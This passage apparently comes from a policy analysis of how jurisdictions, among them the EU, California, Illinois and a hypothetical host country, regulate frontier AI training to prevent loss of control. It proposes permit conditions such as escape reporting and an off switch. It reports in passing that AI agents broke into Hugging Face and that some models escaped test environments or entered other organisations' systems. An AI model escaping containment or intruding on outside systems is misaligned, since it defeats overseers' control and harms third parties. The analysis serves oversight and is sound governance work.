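The EU could adopt all five without giving up anything it already has. The AI Office should receive the audits unredacted, and the auditors should meet the Code's standard of independence. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer, but it might still accept an auditor that earns nearly all its income from one developer's fees.

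### How such comparisons go wrong

Counting provisions would give a misleading comparison of jurisdictions. California, New York and Illinois each require developers' frameworks to cover ten topics, and the three lists are almost identical. A count would show 30 duties for the United States, although a developer could meet them all with one document. China would also score highly because it has many AI rules, but few of them concern loss of control of a model.

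Another mistake is to ignore enforcement. On paper, Illinois has the strictest audit rule of these jurisdictions, but the first findings may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. California's first public report on critical incidents is due from January 2027, so outsiders do not yet know how well its reporting rule works. The same scepticism applies to the EU, which has hardly used its powers so far.

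Signatures are the evidence most likely to mislead, because companies publicise them. OpenAI had already signed the Code when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine notes that three of the accord's signatories had already disclosed that models had got out of their test environments or into other organisations' systems. A government needs test records, logs of failed safeguards and evidence from people outside the company to find out what the company has done.

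### A training run in a country with only a cybercrime law

Suppose a country with cheap electricity hosts a large data centre. A foreign company rents 100,000 chips there and trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100, the training takes about 117 days. The company uses the model for its own research and never sells it in the EU. The host country has no AI law, but its cybercrime law punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer system without permission.

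The AI Act probably does not apply to this model, but the host country's duty of prevention does.

The cybercrime law applies to everyone in the country, but it covers intentional break-ins, not the training of a model that might break in on its own. If the model escaped, prosecutors would have to prove that some person intended it, and probably nobody did. The country therefore fails on reach. It also fails on foresight, limit and safeguards, because nobody has to assess the model, stop at any level of risk or isolate the training cluster. It fails on warning too, because the company could discover an escape and not tell the government, which would then have nothing to pass on.

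The country has a partial answer only to the question about vigilance. Its police can investigate computer crime and may be able to seize servers. That could stop a model that has already attacked someone, if the police understand what is happening in time.

This country is not taking reasonable care. If the model escaped and seriously harmed people in another state, that state would have a strong claim.

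#### The least that would be enough

The country doesn't need to copy the Code. It could attach six conditions to the data centre's operating permit, if its permit law allows this:

1. The operator tells the government before a customer starts a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. The developer submits an assessment of loss of control before the run and every three months afterwards. An assessment written for California or under the Code is acceptable if it covers this model.
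3. If the model leaves its isolated environment, the run stops until an independent expert approves new safeguards.
4. The training cluster has no open internet connection, and the operator can halt every chip.
5. The developer reports an escape within 24 hours, and the government warns the states at risk.
6. A named authority inspects the site during each run, with hired experts if necessary, and can order a halt.

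Each condition addresses one question, so removing any of them would leave a question unanswered. Together they require much less than the Code does. They don't include risk tiers, public summaries or a ten-year archive. A few officials could administer them, and the developer could pay for the experts.

#### What the country could say in its defence

The developer's home state should probably supervise the company, but that does not excuse the host government, which also has jurisdiction. Supervision by the home state may reduce what the host has to do. If the developer already sends California summaries of its risks from internal use, the host can ask for copies instead of demanding new summaries.

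The government might also say that it did not know about the training run. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, the run draws about 140 megawatts. Someone in the government must have approved the connection to the grid, and could easily have asked what the electricity was for. The defence would be much stronger if the company had secretly split the run among small data centres in ten countries.

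Nearly any state that can supply 140 megawatts to one customer has the resources to read a report, hire an expert and require an off switch, though a poor country could reasonably say it lacks the resources to build its own AISI.

EU law does not bind the country, but that doesn't change the verdict, because the Code and SB 53 serve here only as evidence of what is feasible.

The government's best defence would be that the developer had taken good precautions anyway, perhaps by isolating the cluster, testing the model thoroughly and having outside experts check its work. These precautions would make an escape less likely, but they would not show that the government had taken care if it knew nothing about them. If officials had asked for the evidence before the run and paid someone competent to check it, they could reasonably claim to have answered the questions on foresight and safeguards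 without passing a new law, though they would still need the power to stop the run.
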